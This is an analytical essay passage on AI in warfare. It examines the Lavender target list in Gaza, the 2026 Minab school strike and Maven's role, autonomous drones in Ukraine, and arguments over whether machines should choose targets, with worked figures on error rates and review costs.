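A check catches mistakes only if it uses information that distinguishes them from correct entries. According to Abraham, the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An officer who checks only that the target is male cannot distinguish a man in any of these groups from a militant. To find the mistake, the officer would have to learn who was using the phone now or what the person actually did, which even an alert officer could not do in twenty seconds.

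The error rate after a review depends on the share of names on the list that are wrong, *e*, and the share of those wrong names that the review catches, *c*. If the review never rejects a correct name, the share of wrong names among those approved is *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*). Suppose a fifth of the people Lavender listed by mistake were women. A check of sex alone would then catch 740 of the 3,700 mistakes and leave 2,960, lowering the error rate only from 10 percent to about 8. A review that caught nine mistakes in ten would leave 370, an error rate of about 1 percent.

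A fuller review would have cost much more time, though perhaps not an impossible amount.

| Time spent on each person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Staff needed to finish in a month (160 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 116 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 463 |

Israel called up some 300,000 reservists in October 2023, so 116 reviewers would have been a small share of its forces. Far fewer of its soldiers could interpret the intelligence, and some targets may have been urgent. But striking a junior militant asleep at home is seldom as urgent as intercepting a missile a minute away, so the checks were probably short more because Israel had decided to attack many people quickly than because it lacked time.

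Mistaken identity was only part of the danger to civilians. If ten strikes on people from the list each killed one bystander, and one of the ten targets was wrongly marked, eleven civilians would die. Without the software's mistake, two of them would have lived, the wrongly marked person and the bystander beside them. The other nine would still have died beside correctly identified militants, because of the decision to bomb homes and the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept.

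### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iranian working week. That morning, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

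The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. The missile was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security points out that only the United States is known to use Tomahawks in this war.

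In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a death toll of at least 175, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives lower figures of 156 from Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, from a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission. These last two nearly agree and include details of who the victims were, so they are probably closest to the truth, though there is still no final count.

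According to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission found in September that the school was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack on the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House rejected the report.

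President Trump had at first suggested that Iran might be responsible. Within two weeks, officials told reporters that the military's own preliminary investigation pointed to an American missile. Shalev writes that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October, so the following account of its contents comes from leaks.

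### Where the wrong data came from

People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency maintains the military's database of possible targets and still listed the building as part of the base. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also heard that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, although its sources disagreed about some details.

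The site's change of use was visible in satellite images. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that images also showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified the school. But reviewers who saw only the old file and didn't compare new images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

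In 2019 one analyst did record changes at the site, which had by then become a school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, nobody choosing targets saw the note, because the computer systems were not connected. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July that officials had kept revalidating the school as a military target. Kaine asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns, and what happens to a target once they do.

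Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets also carried more general warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

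Both accounts can be true, because the warning nobody saw was different from the ones commanders ignored. The analyst's note was about this building, while the alerts only marked the information behind certain targets as old. An alert about old data is easier to dismiss, because most military bases don't turn into schools. If 99 of every 100 old entries were still correct, commanders could ignore many alerts before anything went wrong, but one mistake could still kill more than 150 people.

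### What part AI played

Maven was in use on the day of the strike, and nobody disputes that it sped up American targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer testified to Congress in May that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). It is much less clear whether Maven affected the choice of the school.

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

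If Maven did recommend the site, it might have passed on an entry from the agency's database, ranked that entry above others, or matched it with a missile unit. In each case it would have repeated a human error and perhaps made it look more authoritative. The evidence against the AI would be much more serious if a program had examined current images of the school and labelled it a military building. The leaked findings don't describe such a mistake, and they identify the old database entry as the source of the error.

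Some commentary has focused on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which supplied Maven's language functions. CSIS explains that such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but CSIS says only that Maven as a whole helped to strike that many. Defense One (2026) argues that people have mistaken Claude for the targeting system when it is one part of Maven. None of these accounts shows that Claude proposed the school as a target or checked it.

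AI could have contributed indirectly by raising the number of targets. Semafor says Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, and a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day needs 1,000 checked targets. CNN's sources described a rush to supply them. Commanders might have skipped the checks anyway, since they were planning a surprise attack, and nobody has shown that they would have been more careful with slower software.

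The strike is therefore firm evidence that the military used wrong data and failed to review it properly, but not yet that a machine-learning program mistook a school for a base.

### Does human approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems and the loss of meaningful human control among the concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

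Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told the hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. Some of the witnesses represented organisations that already campaign on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, states that the group has worked for more than a decade to keep meaningful human control over decisions about force.

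The military usually answers that people decide. Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Representative Rob Wittman told NOTUS that he was confident a human was in the loop during strikes. But NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that leaders of the committees that oversee the Pentagon did not know how it was using AI in the war.

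Cooper and Wittman may be right that a person approved every strike, but the witnesses object to what that approval consisted of. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male formally makes the final decision, but has no practical way to stop the attack on the man with the second-hand phone, because the check would not reveal the mistake. An officer can prevent such errors only with independent information about the target, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. In laboratory experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine, which suggests that officers would miss some errors even with more time.

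The people approving the strikes at Minab received alerts that the data were old, and they had the authority to wait. On CNN's account, they had control over the strikes but used it badly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues on similar grounds that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

A bill three House members introduced in July would write both concerns into law. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Officers could satisfy that wording with a 20-second check. A much stronger provision would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. In Gaza, that could have forced someone to look at the raw intelligence.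 But it might not have saved the children in Minab, because commanders could have used the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, which does not depend on AI and would have shown the school as part of a base. The second source has to be recent and independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI.

### What less trust in the software would have prevented

Less trust in Lavender would probably have saved lives, if the officers' account is accurate. The army knew that about one name in ten was wrong, yet treated a brief check as enough. Officers who trusted the program less would have wanted to see why it had marked a person, and would then have found some of its mistakes, such as those caused by a shared name or a phone that had changed hands. Trusting the program less would not have protected the families of correctly identified militants, because commanders had already decided to put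 those families at risk.

It also would not have corrected some of the wrong data. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among their examples. A program trained this way marks other civil defence workers because it has correctly learned the pattern from bad examples. A reviewer who used the same loose definition would approve them as targets, no matter how little he or she trusted the software.

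At Minab, distrusting the software would have done little by itself, because an officer who checked Maven against the original database entry would have found the same mistake. The officers trusted the data too much, and it would have been more useful to question how old the entry was. According to CNN, the targeting platform had flagged the entry's age. If so, the commanders relied too little on its warnings, as did the F-16 pilots who switched off their ground warnings.

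Better software might have caught the error at Minab more easily than those in Gaza. A program could have compared the target list with public maps and directories of schools. This would not have required advanced AI, since public information already identified the school. Another program could have compared satellite images from different years and flagged the new walls and play area. It would only need to detect that the site had changed, and an analyst could then work out what it had become. Leaving that judgement to an analyst would suit the technology's record. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer versions are probably better, and if one wrongly reported a changed wall, it would only waste an analyst's time.

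If such checks flagged one in ten of 1,000 targets, and each flag took an analyst an hour to resolve, the whole list would need only 100 hours of extra work. Connecting the systems that held the 2019 note would have helped too. But a flag on the screen would have failed if commanders had bypassed it as they bypassed the other alerts. The software would have needed to withhold the target until someone named a recent source, and commanders would have had to trust the software enough to accept the delay.

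A more accurate version of Lavender could have wrongly marked fewer people, but it could also have led the army to lengthen the list. If a new program halves the error rate but its users attack ten times as many targets, they make five times as many mistakes.

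## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

The militaries involved in Gaza and Iran say that a person approved every strike there. Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that find and attack a target after launch without anyone's approval. Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Both armies much more often use drones that only steer themselves to a target a person has picked.

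### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers by radio, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The signal is often weakest just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how far they can fly. The pilots are also prime targets, according to Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

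One remedy is automatic terminal guidance, often called the "last mile". The pilot flies the drone within sight of a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, so the attack can continue if the link is lost. The Decoder describes an early example in which a person flew a drone close to a Russian tank, jamming cut the connection, and the drone finished the attack by itself. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet drones in mid to late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with it in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reported that by January 2026 both sides were fielding drones that could complete the last seconds of an attack alone.

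A drone that selects its own target needs no pilot after launch. Its makers train a program on images of certain kinds of object, such as military trucks. Someone then sends the drone to an area, where the program searches the camera's view for those objects and the drone attacks one that the program recognises. This makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, unlike a drone with only terminal guidance, whose target is selected by a person.

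The distinction becomes less clear as software locks on from further away. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, or up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds but needs 72 seconds for 2 kilometres. In that time a civilian car can pull up beside the target or a soldier can surrender, and a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack. The pilot also sees less detail from 2 kilometres away.

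### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft of foam and plywood. Ukraine says Russia had been testing AI-guided versions over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July its operators sent this one towards a particular petrol station, in a group of about six. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

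Ukrainian forensic investigators, drone experts and military officials who examined the wreckage think the drone stayed on course by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, which works without satellite navigation. Near the petrol station, its software was meant to look for a type of object it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steer the drone into one. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality.

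Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drone was fully autonomous. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of six was transmitting radio signals, so a pilot is very unlikely. A pilot could have controlled them through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal, but investigators would probably have found traces of one on drones that came down intact. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.

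None of this shows that the drone could choose a target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna and could use the same camera and computer to find its way. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. But Ukraine has also found one in a Russian cruise missile, so the hardware alone is weak evidence of what the software did.

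The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they had found code on it specifying which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. This code is better evidence, because a drone that only flew to coordinates would not have needed it.

Outsiders could confirm much less. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the debris of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of that drone and its code therefore depends on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. The account has some support from wreckage that Ukraine found before 6 July, which also had a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

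It is very likely, then, that nobody was steering the drone, and fairly likely that it could select its own target. It is unknown whether it had selected one before it hit the wall.

Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another report from her institution, CSIS, concludes that Russia has probably fielded a different fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both can be right if nobody had linked particular deaths to a V2U.

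### Which failure killed them

The immediate cause was a navigation error, possibly because overhead images can be used to locate a drone without showing how tall the buildings are. An older type of drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall.

There is no sign that the drone's software in Zaporizhzhia mistook a civilian for a soldier, an error that critics of autonomous weapons often worry about. The drone may never have come close enough to the petrol station to choose between objects there.

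If the drone had navigated correctly, it would have tried to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii might have lived, but anyone working or refuelling there would have been in danger. People had trained the software to recognise such tanks and sent the drone to a place that had them. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Russia's reasons for choosing these targets are unclear.

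Using an experimental weapon over a city added to the danger. On a test range, a drone that can't clear a building hits an empty one. In a city under attack, the developers can test the drone against real air defences, and its errors harm people on the other side of the war.

The decision to attack petrol stations in a city matters most, because it endangered civilians whether or not the drone worked. Better navigation would mainly have changed which civilians were in danger.

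### When the attacker accepts civilian deaths

Russian commanders may have misjudged the drone, as the term "over-trust" implies, but there is little reason to think that a better estimate would have stopped them. Correcting such a mistake protects civilians only if the commander gives some weight to their lives. In an invented example, a commander believes that one drone in ten will crash among bystanders, when the true figure is three in ten. On learning this, a commander who wants to spare civilians might cancel the attack, but one who doesn't care about them loses only a cheap drone in each crash and would cancel only if too many drones were missing their targets.

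Over-trust explains a death only if the people in charge would have acted differently had they understood the system accurately. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have fired if they had known the computer's label was wrong. But better information about Lavender would not have saved the families of correctly identified militants in Gaza, because commanders had accepted the families' deaths in advance.

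The deaths in Zaporizhzhia seem more like those of the families. The Russians probably did not mean to hit that wall, and in a narrow sense the three deaths were unintended. But anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can foresee that it may kill civilians. Unless the commanders had reason to expect nobody there, they accepted that risk, and the problem was not misplaced trust in the drone, since a more dependable one would help them hit more petrol stations.

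### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have used target-selecting drones against people two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

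The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is thin. According to AI Directory, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the manufacturer Aero Center, said there was no video of what the drones attacked. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Many other weapons kill people at the front, so the bodies alone don't show what killed them. The manufacturer also benefits if people believe its weapons work.

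The instruction to destroy everything is troubling even if the drones hit nobody, because it makes the attack's safety depend on people knowing beforehand that the area contains only enemy fighters. Drones following it would not spare a civilian, a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender. Soldiers do surrender on this front. CSIS quotes a Russian who saw drones but no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up.

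Ukraine has carried out at least one more recent set of tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, interviewed shortly after he lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country had tested a drone that chooses targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone was not yet in mass production. In late August, Meduza wrote that no deaths had been reported from these strikes.

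Ukraine is also automating attacks on uncrewed targets. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95 percent of the process of shooting down a Shahed long-range attack drone, from the interceptor's launch to the Shahed's destruction. The system has passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. Such a system endangers people in the air only if it can mistake a crewed aircraft for a Shahed, though falling debris can still hurt people below.

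### The reasons officials give

Fedorov wants these weapons mainly to save soldiers. He told Kramer that "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible". Russia has many more troops than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials told CSIS that taking their own soldiers out of direct combat was a necessity. Fedorov also sees the weapons as a deterrent. razomua.media quotes him calling them "the new nuclear weapons" and predicting that countries that have them will be safe.

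The argument about saving soldiers is strong for drones in general but weaker for drones that choose their own targets, because a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of the trenches. Letting the drone choose protects Ukrainian soldiers further only if it allows pilots to move out of reach, or if jamming would otherwise cut the link before a pilot could find a target. Nobody has published figures for how often either happens. Fedorov may also have a personal interest, since he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. The Red Cross disagrees with him and opposes AI weapons that act without human involvement.

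### How much automatic guidance helps

The best-known figures come from CSIS, whose researchers interviewed Ukrainian officers and officials as well as Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drones under manual control hit their targets about 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation about 70 to 80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two.

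At the middle of each range, a force needs about 667 manually flown drones to score 100 hits, and 567 of them miss. With autonomous navigation it needs about 133, of which 33 miss. Fewer misses could also make attacks safer for bystanders, because a drone that misses may explode somewhere else.

These figures don't come from a controlled trial. Manufacturers have an interest in high numbers, and units may have used the new drones on easier targets. CSIS acknowledges that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a "reasonable radius". Most importantly, the improvement comes from navigation and steering, which can work with a target a person has chosen, so the figures are not evidence that letting the drone choose would raise the hit rate further.

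Ukraine announced a more systematic test in September 2026. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence, describes how seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres and lock on from at least 500 metres away, and the pilot then let go of the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice, and the organisers recommended that the military buy their products.

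Three attempts are too few to tell a good product from a mediocre one. If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing by hitting at least twice in three attempts is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance. If all seven products hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6 percent, so as a group they probably hit more often than that. One or two of the six that passed could still be poor.

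The test also measured only whether the drones could hit the vehicle. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions decoys, jamming, or civilian or friendly vehicles nearby. If none were present, a drone that attacked any vehicle it detected would have passed. The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is a count, not a hit rate, so it might only mean that Ukraine is using many more of these drones.

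### Why operators have held back

CSIS studied Ukraine's drones and found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software had trouble tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets. CSIS also credits AI with seeing through camouflage and decoys, so performance probably varied widely. If the software was that unreliable, leaving the choice of target to people was sensible caution rather than a failure to use a life-saving system.

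The reported gains from terminal guidance are very large, yet in 2024 Ukraine began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The technology was new, so a shortage of working products may explain the small purchase better than distrust does. By September 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and the ministry wanted to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible.

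Some generals have called Fedorov's ideas naive or fanciful, but the dispute Kramer describes is about robots replacing infantry and how to spend the budget, not about whether software can identify a target. If anything, quick adoption may now lead to over-trust. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. That makes the drones available to many more people but leaves little time to learn in which situations the software fails, which was also a weakness in the training of Patriot crews.

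The ministry says it is holding back for ethical reasons, and that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. That is true of terminal guidance, but it is hard to reconcile with the drones that Fedorov described in Crimea, unless deciding to launch a drone counts as deciding on the strike. By that standard, a human also made the decision in Zaporizhzhia, since Russian operators chose the petrol station.

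## Does holding back cost civilian lives?

Ukraine's defence ministry gives ethical reasons for keeping people in charge of strikes. Some scholars think the ethical choice is to use a machine if it would make fewer fatal mistakes than a soldier, because refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

### Arkin's argument

The best-known version comes from the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article from 2010. It has four steps:

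1. Soldiers in combat kill people they should not, mostly by mistake but sometimes on purpose.
2. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first.
3. For this and other reasons, engineers could build a robot that obeys the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.
4. An army that could use such a robot but refuses to will kill civilians who would otherwise have lived.

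Arkin implies the last step by calling the goal "worth pursuing vigorously". The robot only has to be better than soldiers in comparable circumstances, not perfect.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state that wants to use it proves that it can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers can. He expects some weapons to meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may never meet it in close fighting in cities. He thinks it is wrong to reject a weapon that meets the standard and would kill fewer civilians.

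### How often soldiers get it wrong

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10 percent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people. The survey supports Arkin's view that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it doesn't measure how often they kill the wrong person.

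*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) is a better source on killing. It is a report for CNA, a research organisation that has advised the US military on civilian casualties since the Iraq war, and it draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 real incidents. In about half the incidents in Afghanistan, the people attacked as the target were themselves civilians. American commanders had wrongly assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. They based the measures they tried between 2006 and 2008 on that assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising.

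That half is a share of incidents, and the error rate depends on the total number of strikes. Fifty misidentifications in 1,000 strikes would mean soldiers chose the wrong target 5 percent of the time, but in 10,000 strikes the rate would be 0.5 percent. Colonel Mapes found a similar gap in the Air Force's crash statistics, which left out hours flown.

One of Heller's critics, the legal scholar Marta Bo, objected that nobody can compare AI and human targeting errors without statistics on the human ones. Heller replied that psychologists have studied decisions under stress in other ways, and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but neither shows how often soldiers choose the wrong target in battle.

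Without knowing how often soldiers would have made the same mistake, we can't tell whether a machine prevents wrongful attacks or adds to them. Suppose a machine attacks the wrong target in 2 percent of cases. If soldiers would have done so in 5 percent, the machine prevents 30 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 cases. If they would have done so in 1 percent, it adds 10. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven, one of the few direct comparisons available, human analysts did better than the software.

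### Which benefits require the machine to decide

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might behave better than a soldier. Several would also apply if a person still decided whether to fire.

| Arkin's reason | Could a person keep the decision and still get the benefit? |
|---|---|
| The robot need not protect itself | Yes, with a remote-controlled robot |
| It has better sensors | Yes, if the operator sees what they detect |
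| It feels no anger or fear | Partly: a distant operator is safe but still has emotions |
| It does not distort evidence to fit a belief | Partly: software can point out contradictions, but the operator may ignore them |
| It combines information faster | Partly: a person can use the result but can't respond as fast |
| It can record and report crimes | Yes: this needs no weapon at all |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could safely have waited if they had been operating the battery from a distance, without needing to hand the decision to the computer. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly argues that keeping soldiers out of danger is a reason for remote control, and that it justifies autonomy only where people can't react fast enough, as in missile defence.

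People can also be patient when they are not in immediate danger. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children.

The case for removing the person is strongest where emotion or expectation distorts the decision. Arkin cites the Vincennes, whose crew reported that a climbing airliner was diving. A program reading the altitude figures would not have made that mistake, but it might have made one that had nothing to do with emotion, as Patriot's computer did when it labelled a descending Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

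Arkin also reports a finding that may weaken the argument. In one set of interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure. But if soldiers often hold back from killing, some of the people they spare are probably civilians, and a robot would not have that reluctance.

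### What a future machine can prove about a present one

Arkin was convinced that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, but he also wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. The unsolved problems he listed included software that could tell combatants from civilians better than people can. Without such software, a robot's ability to hold its fire does little good, because the robot will eventually fire at the wrong person.

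In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorists Schwarz and Renic (2025) call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people "an article of faith". They traced two of the accuracy figures in Heller's earlier work, both close to 95 percent, to companies' publicity for their own products. One figure was for a scanner that detects hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels, which don't have the shelling or camouflage of a battlefield.

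Heller accepts that companies exaggerate. But he points out that armies can't train soldiers for every situation either, and that developers can give a machine far more practice than a person, who has to eat and sleep. He adds that realistic practice is easier to arrange for a machine because it doesn't have to include the fear of death. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a machine's training has to reproduce whatever could mislead the machine, including an enemy's decoys and disguises, and the enemy can invent new ones after the training ends.

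Heller also argues that the laws of war rely mostly on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, which software could learn to recognise. This is plausible for regular armies, but the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan wore no uniforms, which was one reason American forces so often mistook civilians for them. Soldiers most need help in wars like these, where software would also have fewer visible signs to recognise.

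Software has improved greatly since Arkin wrote, and some of the critics' pessimism about image recognition may soon be outdated, but their demand for evidence from actual use will still apply. Heller agrees with that demand in principle, since he places the burden of proof on the state.

People may also die while the machine is being improved. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz warn that systems which improve by trial and error will often kill people in the process. Suppose that for its first three years, a new weapon causes 20 more civilian deaths a year than soldiers would, and after that 10 fewer a year. It would take six more years to offset the 60 extra deaths, and the war might end before then. The people killed in the early years would also not be the ones saved later.

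### Using AI to warn instead of to fire

Lewis and Ilachinski start from a different question: what goes wrong when civilians die, and which of those failures could software catch? They propose four kinds of warning as a place to start:

- People have entered the area around a target. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike and so fail to see someone walking or driving into range.
- The scene has changed since analysts estimated how many civilians were at risk. An extra car beside a house may mean that a family has arrived.
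- The vehicle or group under surveillance is no longer the same one. Operators can lose track of a militant's car in traffic and follow a civilian's instead.
- A building carries a protective symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent. Operators may miss one because they are concentrating on a threat, or because an infrared camera makes colours hard to distinguish.

The symbol detector is the simplest, and the Australian military has tested one in field experiments. It would only give a warning, because a hospital can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the symbol. Comparing old and new images might have exposed the error at Minab.

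Lewis and Ilachinski apply the idea to an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The military believed it had hit a suicide bomber's car, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. A warning about people entering the courtyard might have made the crew pause. A map of aid organisations might have shown that one of the car's stops was the office of the driver's employer. The military routinely looked for visits to suspicious places but had no routine for finding signs that someone was harmless. Software that searched only for threats would have had the same bias.

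These warnings can help even when many are false alarms. Suppose unnoticed civilians are present at 50 of 1,000 planned strikes, and a detector finds 80 percent of them but raises a false alarm at 10 percent of the other strikes. It gives 135 warnings, of which 40 are correct. The crew would delay 95 strikes unnecessarily but could spare the civilians at 40. A weapon that fired on each of those 135 detections would do far more harm with the same accuracy.

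The detector would still miss civilians at 10 strikes, so the lack of a warning would not prove that an area was empty. Crews could also ignore the warnings, as commanders reportedly did before Minab. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* acknowledges that no solution will entirely remove the risk of civilian harm.

### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for machine warnings from his own experience. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the fire hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

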